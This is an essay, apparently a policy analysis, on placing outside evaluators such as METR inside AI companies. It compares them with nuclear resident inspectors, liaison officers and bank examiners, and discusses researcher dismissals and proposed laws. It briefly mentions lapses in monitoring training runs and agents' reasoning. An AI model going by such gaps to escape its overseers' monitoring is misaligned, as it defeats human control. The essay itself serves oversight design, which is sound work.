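Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, a site with one or two reactors normally has two resident inspectors, and a site with three reactors has three. The senior resident inspector coordinates the NRC's work at the site. Inspectors visiting from a regional office or headquarters contact the senior resident before they arrive, and explain their findings to him or her before presenting them to the plant's managers. Otherwise the two grades work under much the same rules. A resident promoted to senior resident takes on more responsibility for other inspectors' work but gains no power to give the plant orders.

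Both grades have very wide access. NRC regulations require the plant's owner to provide an office on site and to give residents "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and complied with security and safety controls. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR similar access.

Residents spend much of their time finding out what is going on. According to the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), they walk through the control room looking for alarms and odd readings, read the operators' logs several times a week, sit in on the plant's meetings and tour the buildings. They may accompany an operator on his rounds to learn about faults and workarounds that nobody has written down. If a question takes more than about half an hour, they open a formal inspection.

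Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at weekends, on holidays or between about six in the evening and six in the morning, and they should avoid a predictable pattern. Those periods add up to more than 5,600 hours a year, so the minimum covers less than 1 per cent of them. If the engineer had made the Thursday evening remark at a nuclear plant, there would probably have been no inspector there to hear it.

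### What a resident may decide alone

A resident inspector who sees an unsafe practice must tell the plant's staff immediately and make every reasonable attempt to stop it. NRC inspectors may not let a violation continue to collect evidence for a penalty, even if speaking up weakens the agency's case. Inspectors of any grade can warn the staff without asking permission.

Beyond that, their authority is limited. Inspectors can tell managers whether something complies with the NRC's requirements, but they should not say what they expect the managers to do about it. At the meeting that closes an inspection, they must explain that their findings are preliminary and that NRC management may change them. If the plant's representatives become too argumentative, the inspector leading the meeting should end it and inform an NRC manager. That inspector resembles Schelling's negotiator with fixed instructions,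 and has little reason to continue an argument they can't settle.

The inspector's supervisor works in an NRC regional office. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, supervisors should talk to their residents several times a week. They discuss findings with the residents before the closing meeting so that the plant doesn't hear conflicting messages, and they oversee decisions about how serious a finding is and whether to take enforcement action. They also check that inspectors keep to the agency's positions and don't offer personal interpretations. A resident therefore represents the NRC at the plant every day, but mostly conveys what the agency has already decided.

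Senior officials hold the power to order a shutdown. *Delegation of Authority to Issue Orders in Response to Imminent Security Threats* (Reyes, 2006) sets out how this works in one kind of emergency. Luis Reyes, then the NRC's executive director for operations, could issue orders to any licence holder. The director of the office that regulates reactors could issue orders that took effect immediately, including spoken ones. Immediate effect matters because a company can ordinarily challenge an order before it takes effect, as the NRC (2015) explained when it revised its rules on immediate orders. A spoken order takes only a phone call, so most of the delay is likely to come from convincing the director that the order is necessary.

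Some shutdowns don't require an order. If a plant finds a leak in the sealed system that holds the reactor's cooling water, its operating rules require it to shut down within 36 hours. A resident who discovers such a leak only has to show it to the operator. An AI company could adopt a similar rule that keeps a training run paused until someone confirms that the monitoring is on. If the company broke that rule, even the most junior evaluator could point to it, and the head of training would have to explain the violation.

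### Ten years at one plant

Residents may stay at one site for up to ten years, a limit that took effect on 1 July 2026. The limit was seven years in the June 2025 version of the manual (NRC, 2025). Promotion at the same site doesn't restart the clock. Normally, an inspector who leaves can't return as a resident, though a regional administrator may allow it after at least four years in other posts. A replacement can arrive up to a year before the old inspector leaves, which gives the newcomer time to learn the plant from their predecessor.

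Ten years is twice the usual limit for American bank examiners, and it leaves plenty of time for capture. As further precautions, residents spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and a supervisor should watch each inspector at work at least once a year. The supervisor also records in the annual review whether the inspector is still objective. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, so an inspector who has come to hate the plant's managers is not objective either.

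Regional managers also ask the plant's managers what they think of the NRC's work. Their answers could expose an inspector who bullies people or gets facts wrong. Asking also gives the plant a chance to complain about an inspector who is merely thorough. The manual tells NRC managers to check whether complaints are valid before acting on them.

A long posting makes more sense at a reactor than at an AI company. Much of a nuclear plant's equipment stays in place for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful. Anthropic is only about five years old, and knowing how it trained models three years ago may be of little use to an evaluator today. METR would therefore lose less than the NRC by rotating people often.

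### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel lid at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had given way, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The agency later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

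Two resident inspectors had worked at the plant during those years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes the signs that the NRC knew about:

- Before mid-1998, the plant lost about 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute, or less, to leaks nobody had located. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, still well above the old level.
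- The coolers that chill the air around the reactor had seldom needed cleaning. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid off them 28 times.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. From 1998 to 2002, boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected particles of rust.
- During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed one of the residents a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid.

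The resident did not remember the photographs, but did not dispute the official's account. He told GAO that he would not have thought them significant, because he did not know what rust and boric acid together might mean. The other resident thought he may well have read the report. If so, he would have seen that FirstEnergy planned to clean the lid and assumed it would do so before restarting. FirstEnergy's records later indicated, incorrectly, that it had finished the cleaning.

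GAO's account doesn't suggest that a lack of authority held the residents back. They had the same access to the plant and its documents as employees, and nobody appears to have refused them anything about the lid. If they had shown that the vessel was leaking, the 36-hour rule would have required a shutdown. They needed technical experience with this kind of corrosion and a reason to check whether the cleaning had happened, and a promotion would not have given them either.

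The residents were also short of time. FirstEnergy and other plant owners typically wrote several hundred reports a month about problems at each plant, and the residents could follow up only a few. The regional office had trouble elsewhere and left the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse empty for most of the year ending in June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Because the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, it also sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions.

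An NRC task force reached a similar view. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it found that the damage was preventable. The NRC and the industry had failed to follow up on experience at other plants, FirstEnergy had not made sure safety problems got enough attention, and the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

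### A phone line that carried the wrong things

Davis-Besse is evidence against relying on a good phone line instead of a senior person on site. The NRC's residents, regional staff and headquarters already held daily conference calls, but people didn't routinely pass on information they considered unimportant. A specialist might have recognised the combination of acid, rust and rising leakage, but word of it didn't reach one. The regional branch chief responsible for inspections of the lid during the 2000 shutdown later said he hadn't known about the acid leaks.

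Better communication might not have been enough either. NRC officials told GAO that even if more people had known, the agency would have acted only if it considered the signs a significant safety concern. The leakage was always below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. Starting in 2000, the NRC also limited its inspection reports to matters of more than minor significance, so the reports no longer mentioned the leaks.

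The NRC still tells inspectors not to track minor findings and leaves those to the plant. This is sensible, because tracking every small problem would leave inspectors no time for other work. But the agency now treats leaks of cooling water differently. Under its guidance on plant status, residents watch for changes in unexplained leakage, compare them with other readings such as humidity and radiation, and regularly report the leak rate to their branch chief. The branch chief should therefore hear about a rising leak even when the resident thinks it is harmless.

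METR could likewise choose a few figures for its evaluators to send back to the home office every week. One might be the number of hours training runs went unmonitored, with the company's explanation for each gap. A single gap of twenty minutes means little, but a colleague who saw the number double three weeks in a row would have reason to ask why. Anthropic would have to agree to let the embedded team share these figures.

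### Headquarters had the power and hesitated

The people who did have the authority also struggled with Davis-Besse. In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency then compromised on mid-February.

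GAO could not judge whether this was reasonable, because the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant and had kept few records of its reasoning. The agency had instead used guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence. Its risk estimate was flawed and too low, but still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed.

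In the NRC's defence, nobody there knew about the hole, and the compromise added only about six weeks to the original deadline. The reactor survived the extra weeks. But the decision-makers were senior people who did not work alongside the plant's engineers every day. They had legal power, technical staff and months to think, and still had no agreed test for when to say no. Without a written policy on restarts, METR's duty manager could end up bargaining with the company in much the same way.

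### Liaison officers speak for someone

Armies, by contrast, use liaison officers to help commanders understand each other's plans and intentions when their forces are fighting side by side or belong to different countries. Messages through the usual channels can be slow and easy to misread, so each commander places an officer in the other's headquarters.

American military doctrine treats a liaison officer as the commander's representative. It stresses that the commander must have confidence in the officer, who has to explain how the commander thinks as well as pass on messages. The officer also needs enough knowledge and standing for the host's staff to take them seriously. No single rank is required. An experienced sergeant can do the job in some units, though a very junior person may struggle to get a hearing at a general's headquarters.

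Even so, a liaison officer can't promise the unit's troops for a new operation without the commander's approval. The officer can state the commander's position and explain what the unit can do, but has to call home if the host proposes something unexpected. So the difference from a resident inspector is smaller than it first appears. Both speak for an organisation within limits it has set, but the liaison officer has more room to interpret its wishes.

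It makes sense to give a liaison officer that extra room because the two commanders usually want to win the same battle, so an officer who grows fond of the host's staff does limited damage. In Dessein's terms, the conflict of interest is small, which favours delegation. An evaluator who came to sympathise with an AI company eager to finish its training run would be a bigger risk. Doctrine also describes only what armies want from liaison officers, and doesn't show that senior ones do better.

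Exchange officers, unlike liaison officers, fill a post in the host's own organisation and take daily direction from its officers. US Department of Defense rules bar a foreign exchange officer from also representing their own government, which is a foreign liaison officer's role. This separation protects both sides, because the host can give exchange officers the information they need for their work without treating every conversation as a message to a foreign government, and colleagues don't mistake an exchange officer's opinion for their government's position.

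Goodfire's researchers are closer to exchange officers, since they are at OpenAI mostly to help it. Someone in that position may learn more than an evaluator would, because engineers tend to tell colleagues about problems they want help with. But if Goodfire's people were also expected to report safety breaches to the public, the engineers might stop asking for help. An organisation that wants to do both should probably send different people to help and to report, and tell the host's staff who has which role.

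### Thursday evening with a resident or a liaison officer

Suppose METR had copied the NRC. At seven o'clock the evaluator hears that the monitoring was off. By a quarter past, without asking METR for permission, she has told the head of training and the company's safety staff what she heard, and that a restart without monitoring would break the company's written commitments. She doesn't propose when or how the run should resume. Then she opens the logs and phones METR's duty manager, who has clearance to see them.

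The duty manager brings in a colleague who understands logging systems. The colleague asks whether a backup system might have recorded the run, and the evaluator goes to find out. NRC inspectors can similarly consult specialists at headquarters, who typically answer a simple question within minutes or a couple of hours. By about nine, METR has a position, and its director phones the company's chief executive. An NRC director could order a nuclear plant to shut down at this point, but METR's director can only object and say that METR will publish the objection.

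Now suppose METR had sent someone more like a liaison officer. He discussed gaps in monitoring with METR's director on Monday, so he knows METR would accept a short delay followed by a restart with all monitoring switched on. He can tell the head of training this by half past seven. If the head of training agrees, the matter is settled before the resident's duty manager has finished reading the logs. If the head of training instead offers to monitor half the machines, the liaison has to phone the director, because the two of them never discussed that option.

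He therefore saves an hour or two on questions that METR has foreseen. That probably makes no difference with thirteen hours until the restart, but it would matter a great deal if the run were due to resume at half past seven that evening. The liaison design also leaves more room for capture, because the liaison can give the company METR's agreement before anyone outside has looked at the evidence. The resident could still decide that the remark isn't worth a phone call, which is roughly what happened at Davis-Besse. Requiring her to report every gap in monitoring, however dull, would make that less likely.

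A junior evaluator with a duty to raise the alarm and a reliable number to call should handle most likely findings about as well as a senior one. Someone must answer that number at night and on weekends, though, and be able to state METR's position without gathering a committee. That probably requires at least three or four cleared people taking turns, which is a lot for a small nonprofit, and the company must consent to each of them. METR could test the arrangement by having an evaluator call at eleven on a Saturday night with an invented problem and timing how long a decision takes.

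## What does the posting cost the person who takes it?

METR had about 35 employees in August 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The six it has placed at Anthropic would be about a sixth of its staff, and a night rota would need several more cleared colleagues. METR has to find people who are willing to go before it decides how senior they should be. A well-known researcher usually gives up more than a recent graduate by taking such a post, mostly shares and other work, though the secrecy may be harder on the graduate.

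### Good salaries and no shares

METR pays well by most standards. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and possibly much more for exceptional researchers. In August, METR advertised salaries of up to $503,000. On its *Careers* page, it promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", along with a retirement plan and free dinners.

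But METR's salaries come without stock, though they are close to those at AI companies, its president, Chris Painter, said, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview. Anthropic is preparing to list on the stock market, so its employees' shares could soon be worth a great deal and be easier to sell.

The pay gap is probably widest for the people with the most standing. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, reported that some AI companies were making eight-figure offers, and that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was said to have won over one exceptional intern with a $20 million package. Someone on METR's top advertised salary would need about forty years to earn that. The package is a rumour about one person, so it is weak evidence of what safety researchers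 usually earn. Still, the top of METR's research pay range is less than twice the bottom, while a company that badly wants a famous researcher can add shares worth many years' salary.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told Business Insider that money was not the main obstacle to growth. She said METR could raise what it needed and ideally wanted a team many times larger, but there were too few suitable people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the organisation could study. Higher pay would help only with qualified people who prefer to work elsewhere, and it is unclear how many of them there are. Painter thought more company employees might join METR, even without stock, if there were a clear system of regulation.

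Access, as well as money, draws experts into AI companies. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, described economists and philosophers leaving universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where even an entry-level post can pay far more than a professorship. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, argued that companies make many of the most important decisions about AI out of outsiders' sight. Hashim suggested that access might tempt experts even more than pay does. If so, embedding could help METR recruit, because an evaluator at Anthropic can now see much of what an employee sees without joining the company.

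### Shares the evaluator already owns

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That condition could cost a former Anthropic employee a lot of money, though it costs nothing to a graduate who has never worked there. The former employee may be someone the engineers trust, and may know where the useful records are.

Selling may also take time, because private companies control when their staff can sell. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, later wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but that chances to sell were occasional and OpenAI did not allow her to donate the shares or give them to a colleague. In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to give away 80 per cent of any OpenAI equity. That removed most of her personal stake in the company's success, but few people would make such a pledge to qualify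 for a job.

Some people have made a similar financial sacrifice to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

METR could make the condition easier to meet by recruiting a former employee months before the posting starts, so that she has time to sell her shares. American federal officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax, but a nonprofit's staff cannot. Anthropic's condition covers only equity in the company under evaluation, although an evaluator inside Anthropic who still owned OpenAI stock might profit from a damaging report.

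### One company at a time

AI companies fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors. In October, Reuters reported two ideas under discussion to prevent this. One would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The other would have the company's employees observe the embedded team while it works, which would make a private conversation with an engineer almost impossible.

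The reported terms at Anthropic include neither of these. Instead, according to Clubic, the company withholds its model architecture because its evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic said it would generally try to share the architecture too, after internal approval, when the stakes justified it. An evaluator who agreed to work only at Anthropic might be able to ask for more access in return.

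A junior evaluator gives up little by committing to one company, since she probably works on one at a time anyway. METR's most experienced people are useful partly because they can advise on several assessments and recognise an excuse they have heard at another company. If METR committed its chief scientist to Anthropic for a year, it would lose his help with other companies. Many senior people may accept only short postings, like the six days that two chief scientists spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

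The secrecy also applies outside the office. An embedded evaluator can't present a strange result at a conference, and months of good work may be redacted. The evaluator can't even casually ask a friend at METR whether the result looks familiar, because METR guards against leaks by its own staff too, as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains.

A year with few publications probably hurts younger researchers more than established scientists, because younger researchers need published work to find their next job. But established scientists may be less free to speak publicly. Those who normally comment on AI risks will have to check every remark for anything they learned inside the company, and readers may look for hints in what they leave out. METR could help both groups by naming evaluators in its reports and setting aside some time for research they can discuss openly.

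### The bank examiner's year

Under a change Congress made in 2004, American banking law requires senior examiners who leave a federal banking agency or a Federal Reserve Bank to wait a year before doing paid work, including consulting, for a bank they examined or the company that controls it. The rule applies to anyone who was the bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year in the job. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from the industry of up to five years, or both.

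Regulators define a senior examiner as one with continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a particular bank. Under this law, ordinary members of the team can join the bank without waiting, although other ethics rules still apply to them. In 2016 the Federal Reserve widened its definition to include deputies and some other team leaders.

Congress acted after Senate investigators looked into Riggs Bank in Washington, which had weak controls against money laundering. According to the investigators, the OCC's examiner-in-charge at Riggs advised his superiors against formal action in 2001, then took a job at the bank the following year. Nobody can be sure what motivated his advice. But a junior examiner would have had much less influence, so it made sense for Congress to concentrate on examiners in charge.

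Under the law, promotion does close off a likely employer for a year. A bank examiner has plenty of others to choose from, because the bar covers only the bank where he held the senior post, but an AI evaluator has far fewer. If METR adopted a similar rule, someone leaving its Anthropic team could still join OpenAI or Google, but a bar covering every leading developer would rule out most of the jobs that need her skills. A year is also a long time to be away from a field that changes so quickly.

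Public accounts of the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention a cooling-off period. METR could afford to pay people to wait one out, at least on a small scale. Paying six evaluators $450,000 each for a year would cost $2.7 million, less than 4 per cent of the $71 million in commitments METR announced in August. The six could spend the year training new evaluators, or serving as the cleared colleagues who answer the phone at night.

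Nuclear resident inspectors have to live within reach of the plant, often far from a large city, and may have to move again because of the ten-year limit. This is more disruptive for an inspector with children at school and a partner who works locally than for a single inspector of 27, who may hardly mind. Location is less of a problem for METR's evaluators, because METR's Berkeley office is across the bay from Anthropic's headquarters.

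### Does the hope of a job make monitors lenient?

A cooling-off period is worthwhile only if the prospect of a job makes a monitor's judgement worse. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic may go easy on the managers who might hire him. But that hope could also make him stricter, because companies need people who can find faults before outsiders do, and he might try to impress the managers by finding one that everyone else had missed.

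deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found evidence of this second effect in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, by whether criminal proceedings followed, and by whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. If anything, the SEC was tougher in cases handled by lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against it.

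Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large collection of published CVs to track people moving between banks and their regulators. More people moved in both directions when regulators enforced the rules more intensely. Lucca and colleagues thought it more likely that banks wanted people who understood the rules, especially when breaking them was risky, than that they were rewarding past favours. If banks mainly hired regulators as a reward, one would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was light. One danger is that a regulator who plans to sell this knowledge later may prefer complicated rules. The study followed overall flows of staff, so it doesn't show whether a particular examiner went easy on a future employer.

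Patent examiners provide the best evidence of leniency. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later go to work for the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners' grant rate was more than a tenth higher for the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiners might have hoped to work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. It also led the agency to issue weaker patents, judging by how often later patents cited them.

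These results may be compatible. A lawsuit is public, so a law firm looking for a good litigator can see who won. A patent examiner makes many small decisions, and if one is generous, few people will notice outside the applicant's firm, which may also be hiring. An embedded evaluator does both kinds of work. A severe, careful report with his name on it would impress almost any future employer, including a rival of the host. But if he accepts a weak explanation on the Thursday evening, perhaps only the head of training will ever know, and she may remember it kindly when he applies for a job.

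So it may be more useful to check the evaluator's private decisions than to make him wait a year after leaving. But none of these studies followed people who worked inside the organisation they were judging, and AI has unusually few employers. A senior evaluator who can accept explanations on METR's behalf has more to offer a prospective employer than a junior one who has to pass them on.

A strict bar on joining a developer afterwards could also make recruitment harder. Lucca and colleagues found that banking regulators lost more people to the private sector in good times, and that their better-educated staff tended to leave sooner. AI companies are growing very fast. A talented engineer might be willing to spend two years at METR only if she could join a developer afterwards.

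People in AI evaluation already change employers often. Barnes went from OpenAI to an organisation that now assesses it. METR's staff list includes Ryan Greenblatt, who was at Redwood when he investigated the Hugging Face attack. We can't tell from these moves whether anyone's judgement suffered. Someone who has left a company may be too hard on it because of an old quarrel, or too gentle because friends still work there. But a ban on hiring from the industry would probably exclude many of the people best able to understand what they see inside an AI company.

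### What talking to evaluators cost three OpenAI researchers

The posting can also harm the host's employees, particularly those who talk to the evaluator. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment teams. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

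Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he was told verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

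Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

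OpenAI said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter. METR declined to comment.

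Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. The researchers gave the fuller account, but they may not know everything OpenAI found, and they have an interest in how the story looks. OpenAI has published few details. thezvi, who was suspicious of the company, accepted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it might have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little. Both sides may be partly right. A person whose job is to talk to METR could break a confidentiality rule while doing that job properly, especially if nobody had made the limits clear.

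Any company that lets evaluators in must be able to dismiss someone who actually leaks its secrets. But its other employees will judge a dismissal by what they hear about it. CNBC reported that some of Balesni's former colleagues worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside groups. Before the dismissals, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A colleague who remembers that post may now be more careful about what they say.

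The engineer who mentions the monitoring on the Thursday evening gains almost nothing by it, and she could lose her job and her unvested shares. The evaluator can't protect her, whatever his rank, because METR has no say over whom the company fires. She might trust an experienced person more to keep her name out of a report, but colleagues are more likely to notice a long talk with a famous visiting scientist than lunch with a junior evaluator.

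Fear also does damage that an evaluator may never notice, since a frightened workforce can sound much like one with no problems. He could look for signs of fear by keeping a rough count of how he learns about problems. If he keeps finding serious faults in the logs that several engineers must have known about but didn't mention, they may be afraid to talk to him.

The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The approved lists in OpenAI's November agreements do this in a sense, but an evaluator is worse off when everyone left off the lists stays silent than when employees are somewhat unsure where the lines are. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers said the new structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

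Under a better rule, the company would promise not to discipline employees for answering an evaluator's questions honestly, even if they reveal more than they should have, as long as the information stays with the evaluator. The company could still punish someone who sent secrets to a rival or a newspaper. The rule could also require the company, if it dismissed someone who had recently worked with evaluators, to explain its reasons in confidence to someone senior at METR. The explanation might not persuade METR, but managers would know they had to give one.

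Evaluators have also asked for protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that listed it among the minimum conditions for evaluators' work. A company would most likely retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from letting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, even though its authors were senior.

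## Who could give an embedded monitor the power to act?

Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, even METR's most senior evaluator has no power to stop a training run, but a contract could give METR more power. For instance, Anthropic could promise not to restart any training run until METR confirms that the monitoring is on. But the company could try to renegotiate that promise once it became inconvenient, and a lawsuit over a breach would take far longer than the run.

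The company's own board, the White House, a licensing law, an insurer or a public supervisor could also give the monitor power to act. Each would change who the monitor works for and who could stop the run if a warning proved right.

### A promise made at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes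 the wording as "auditor or evaluator", so an organisation like METR could fill the outside role.

The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord. A board needs no new law to tell its chief executive to pause a training run, so an evaluator who could call the committee's chair late at night would have a powerful ally. The accord doesn't promise evaluators that right, or any particular access. It has no penalties, and NDTV Profit notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

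Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said ways to address the risks were "still under discussion". For now, an auditor working under the accord has whatever powers the company's contract gives it.

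### Government by phone call

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposed in September 2026 that the White House start by announcing, perhaps publicly, that AI developers should let outside evaluators in permanently and allow them to investigate serious incidents. He expects the companies to agree because they would not want to risk the consequences of refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Meta and xAI value their relations with the administration.

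A few evaluators then work inside each company, where they read the internal chat, look through logs, sit in the cafeteria and ask to speak to executives. They have no authority over the company. If they see something alarming, such as a developer rushing to let AI systems build their own successors, they call a government official who can intervene. The official decides whether to act and, if so, calls the company.

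The government can also take the first step. After an incident, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, could call Sam Altman and tell him to let the investigators in. The White House could ask a company to get an account of its current safeguards from the embedded auditor, or ask the evaluators to check whether a company was following government guidance.

On the Thursday evening, the evaluator might reach an official by eight. The official has never seen a training log and would probably rely heavily on the evaluator's recommendation, which would give the evaluator much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Her rank at METR would matter mainly if it affected whether the official answered. An official is more likely to know METR's president than to know a 26-year-old engineer, so it might be better for the president to call.

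### Why not send civil servants?

Leicht prefers outside organisations partly because the government doesn't have enough qualified people. The National Security Agency can run some tests of models, and he describes the staff of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, as talented. But he thinks CAISI is caught up in its department's politics and unlikely to have the administration's full trust. Several departments also want to control AI policy. If the government built up a team in one department and another gained control, much of the effort could be wasted, whereas an independent evaluator could work for whichever department was in charge.

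Another of Leicht's reasons is that METR and similar groups already know the safety teams and how they talk. He expects that a chat channel would go quiet if government officials joined it. He also thinks it too intrusive for officials to take part in the daily business of private companies, as the Chinese Communist Party does, and wants a layer of separation between the government and the companies.

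These last two reasons are in some tension with the mechanism itself. Engineers may talk freely to METR partly because it isn't the government. If they learned that its evaluators could contact the White House directly, they might start treating the evaluators as officials, especially after seeing OpenAI dismiss three colleagues in a dispute over contact with outsiders. The shortage of qualified civil servants is a stronger reason, though the government could reduce it over time by hiring.

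### Capture, informality and trust

Leicht accepts that friendly evaluators may go easy on their hosts. He argues that the danger is greater today, while companies can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that evaluators with government backing could be less agreeable. Social ties would remain, and he suggests rotating people and building up more organisations. He also concedes that the government would eventually need some staff of its own to oversee the evaluators. That brings back part of the hiring problem, although overseeing a few evaluators takes fewer experts than overseeing every large training run.

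The informality is harder to defend. Leicht says the way the administration now gets its wishes is "not precisely constitutional" and that he would prefer a law, but he doubts Congress would pass one in time. A chief executive can also phone the same official who called the company and ask him to drop the matter, and nobody has to keep a record of the conversation. Bankers similarly went past their examiners to senior people at the OCC.

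The arrangement also depends on the administration's judgement. An official could ignore a warning about a company the president likes, or send evaluators to harass one he doesn't. Leicht admits his plan replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another, but considers that better than leaving the companies in sole control. This is a reasonable case for starting with phone calls, but not for relying on them permanently. He sketches a route from informal requests to written agreements and contracts with the evaluators, then to an industry body that sets standards under government guidance, and finally to a law.

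### Licensed verifiers

A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give outside assessors legal backing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department has licensed to judge whether a developer is doing enough to prevent catastrophes. The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

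Under the bill, an embedded monitor would act on behalf of the licensed verifier. The verifier's staff could demand any unredacted records, access to systems or interviews with company staff reasonably necessary for their work, and a company that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Their work would also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company could impose only narrow security rules. The bill requires continuing assessment but does not require anyone to be based at the company.

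It also provides a way to settle disputes over redactions, which METR lacks at Anthropic. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would rule on a disputed redaction within 30 days. The under secretary, the attorney general and participating state attorneys general could start such a review, but the verifier is not on that list.

Only the commerce secretary could stop a training run. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and the order would bind the company on receipt. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Violating either could cost $10 million a day. The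 company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

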